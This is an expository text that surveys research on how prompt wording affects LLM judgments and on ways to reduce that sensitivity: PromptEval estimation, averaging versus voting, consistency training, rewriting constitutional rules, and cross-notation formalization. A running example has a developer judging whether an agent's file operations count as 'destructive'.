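### Estimating many wordings from few calls

Asking about every case in every wording becomes expensive when there are hundreds of cases. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed a method called PromptEval that runs only a small share of the combinations and estimates the rest. In its simplest form, the probability that prompt template i leads to a correct answer on question j is

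p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))),

where θᵢ describes how well the template works and βⱼ how hard the question is. The method spreads its calls evenly over templates and questions, fits both sets of numbers, and uses them to fill in the combinations that nobody ran. On a large exam benchmark, it accurately estimated the spread of scores over 100 templates with about as many calls as two ordinary evaluations.

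For a coverage judgment, the verdict "destructive" takes the place of a correct answer. θᵢ describes how readily a wording produces that verdict, and βⱼ describes how far the case is from a typical destructive action. If β is 0.2 for the cached file, the probability of a "destructive" verdict is 0.69 under a lenient wording with θ = 1.0 and 0.33 under a strict one with θ = −0.5. With 200 file operations and 80 versions of the question, testing every combination would take 16,000 calls. The developer might need only about 400 if the method worked as well for her as it did on the exam.

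It may not, because the formula, like contextual calibration, assumes that each wording shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every case. Maia Polo and colleagues also estimated average scores over many questions, so the method is safer for estimating the overall share of "destructive" verdicts than for predicting the verdict on a single file.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) later applied the same idea to the answer options. It scores several paraphrases of each option and finds that this narrows the gap between a model's accuracy in English and in Spanish. The gap fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and from 4.0 to 2.7 for Nemotron-3-120B. Phrasing accounted for part of each gap, but the rest remained however many paraphrases the researchers added.

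### When the average matches no real prompt

An average over many wordings can be far from the result for any one of them. Suppose eleven of the developer's wordings call the action "overwriting" the file and nine call it "refreshing" the file. The first group produces 70 "destructive" verdicts in 88 replies, or 80 per cent, and the second produces 18 in 72, or 25 per cent. The overall rate is 55 per cent, but no wording in either group has a probability near that of producing a "destructive" verdict.

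The figure also depends on how she weights the wordings. If "refresh" is the verb used nine times out of ten in the agent's logs, a better estimate for the agent at work is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.80, or about 30 per cent. She should therefore publish the results for each wording along with the average, and take as many wordings as she can from real logs and instructions. The separate results also show that the verb matters.

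Taking a vote instead of an average does not settle such cases either. On three data sets, Subasic and colleagues found that the average score over five prompts correlated with human scores at 0.54 to 0.55. Keeping only the items that more than half the prompts scored the same raised the correlation to 0.55 to 0.63. But on tasks with more than two possible scores, 41 per cent of items had no such majority. When the researchers used the average for those items, the correlation fell below that of plain averaging on two of the three data sets. On those two, the apparent advantage of voting came from leaving out the items that divided the prompts, which are the ones the developer most needs to know about. The researchers did not compare combining prompts with repeating one prompt, so they add that some of the benefit may come simply from asking several times.

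### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training changes a model so that it gives the same answer to equivalent prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes it as rewarding stability between a clean prompt and an altered version, without directly teaching a new answer. Earlier versions matched the model's output probabilities or internal activations, and this paper adds two further internal quantities to match. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains for agreement across prompt variants without labelled answers.

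With yes/no questions, a model can satisfy this goal by always giving the same answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, ran into this problem with MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images. Before training, it gave a confident yes to "Is there pleural effusion?" and a hesitant no to "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same X-ray. Training for consistency alone made it answer "Yes" to everything. The researchers then minimised

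total loss = consistency loss + λ × accuracy loss,

where the first part penalises differences between paraphrases, the second penalises wrong answers, and λ sets their relative weight. On 158 questions, the flip rate fell from 14.6 to 4.4 per cent, while accuracy changed little, from 84.2 to 82.3 per cent. On a second collection of X-rays, the flip rate fell less, from 13.6 to 7.8 per cent.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding consistency alone also improved accuracy on trivia questions. The paper attributes this to correct answers recurring across paraphrases more often than invented ones. Open questions also leave a model less room to earn the reward by always giving the same answer, since no single answer suits them all.

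Neither result transfers easily to "destructive". The word has only two or three possible verdicts, so collapse is a real danger. The accuracy term also requires a correct answer for the cached file, so the developer would have to decide the case herself and train her decision into the model. Without that answer, training could produce either reading.

### Changing the instructions

Any developer can rewrite the specification, even one who cannot train the model. The most detailed test of this approach is *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, which turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude into rules of the form "Your response must ..." and asked five open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied. It measured disagreement by the entropy of the five verdicts, which is 0.72 for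 a four-to-one split and 0.97 for a three-to-two split.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model's judgment differed from the others' in more than half of 1,000 conversations. This happened in 94 per cent of conversations for a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and in 21 per cent for one about respecting freedom of thought. The researchers then took the five rules with the highest entropy and tested them on 5,000 conversations, adding one of twelve interpretive instructions adapted from principles that American judges use. One instruction is to follow the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, and another is to follow the purpose.

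| What the response must do | No instruction | Follow the purpose | Lowest entropy, and the instruction that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.55 (treat any list as complete) |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.57 (give every word some effect) |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.43 (treat any list as complete) |
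| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.40 (follow the purpose) |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.42 (read the parts as compatible) |

Most instructions reduced disagreement, but some slightly increased it, and none was best for every rule. For the rule about humanity's benefit, all twelve lowered average disagreement. But for eleven of them, the typical rise in entropy on conversations where the models had agreed was larger than the typical fall where they had disagreed. Leaving out the instruction doesn't make a model neutral. Without one, all five models leaned on average towards the purpose-based reading when it and the narrow reading gave opposite verdicts.

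In a second experiment, a small model rewrote five other rules. The researchers tested each version with one model, Qwen2.5-32B, using the twelve instructions in turn to simulate twelve interpreters. One method trained the rewriting model with a reward weighted 80% toward agreement and 20% toward staying close to the original text. The best revisions cut average entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10, and most of the seven human annotators thought they largely kept the original meaning.

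One of them nevertheless changed what the rule requires. The original required that a response "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, while the revision requires only that it not "promote or condone" them. (The paper's discussion reverses the two versions, but its lists of rules make the order clear.) A cake recipe satisfies the revision, but because it opposes nothing, interpreters could disagree about whether it satisfies the original. Much of the measured disagreement may therefore have been about how to apply the rule to responses unrelated to torture, slavery or cruelty. The revision resolves that issue but leaves "cruelty" as vague as before.

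A second method, which only prompted the rewriting model with difficult examples, strayed further from the rules' meaning. It turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a demand for an original song or rhyme promoting safe behaviour. Most annotators accepted its revision for only one of the five rules. The experiment did not test whether the original panel of five models would agree on the rewritten rules, or whether their agreement would match what the rules' writers wanted. Detailed rubrics have also led to judgments that agree with each other but are inaccurate.

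If the developer rewrites her rule, the new text may not cover the same cases. "Do not overwrite any file outside the task folder without asking" would probably give steadier verdicts than "Do not take destructive actions without asking", but it no longer covers dropping a database table. She should therefore check the new text against cases she has already decided, then repeat the protocol.

### Disagreement that reveals a choice

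Rewriting a rule first requires finding out which decisions it leaves open, and repeated answers in one form may not reveal them. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models translate descriptions of programming tasks into formal specifications, logical formulas that a computer can check code against. For each task, their system builds two artificial notations that can express the same content but divide it up differently. It accepts a translation only if a solver, a program that checks logical proofs, shows that a formula in one notation is equivalent to a formula in the other.

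One task asks whether a word, or any rotation of it, appears inside another word. The description doesn't specify the answer when the word to look for is empty. Of 22 valid formulas that Qwen3.6-Flash wrote directly, 13 belonged to a group that required "true" in that case, and two belonged to the group that required "false". In the first artificial notation, eight of ten formulas required "false", while in the second all ten required "true". Comparing the notations revealed the omission, but someone who saw only one would have concluded that the description was clear.

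This is a single case, which the researchers found while inspecting results by hand. The two notations can also agree on a wrong formula. On the simpler of two benchmarks, two wrong formulas matched 21.9 per cent of the time across the notations, only slightly less often than the 25.2 per cent within one notation. The method accepted a formula for only 30 per cent of those tasks, compared with 73 per cent for a vote among direct translations, and it used 1.4 times as many tokens as the vote.

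The developer could try something similar by having the agent write her rule once as a list of forbidden commands and once as a test that compares the files before and after an action. The list might always include overwriting, while the test might always allow it if a script can restore the contents. She couldn't determine which version is right by averaging, because she has not yet decided whether a recoverable loss counts as destruction.
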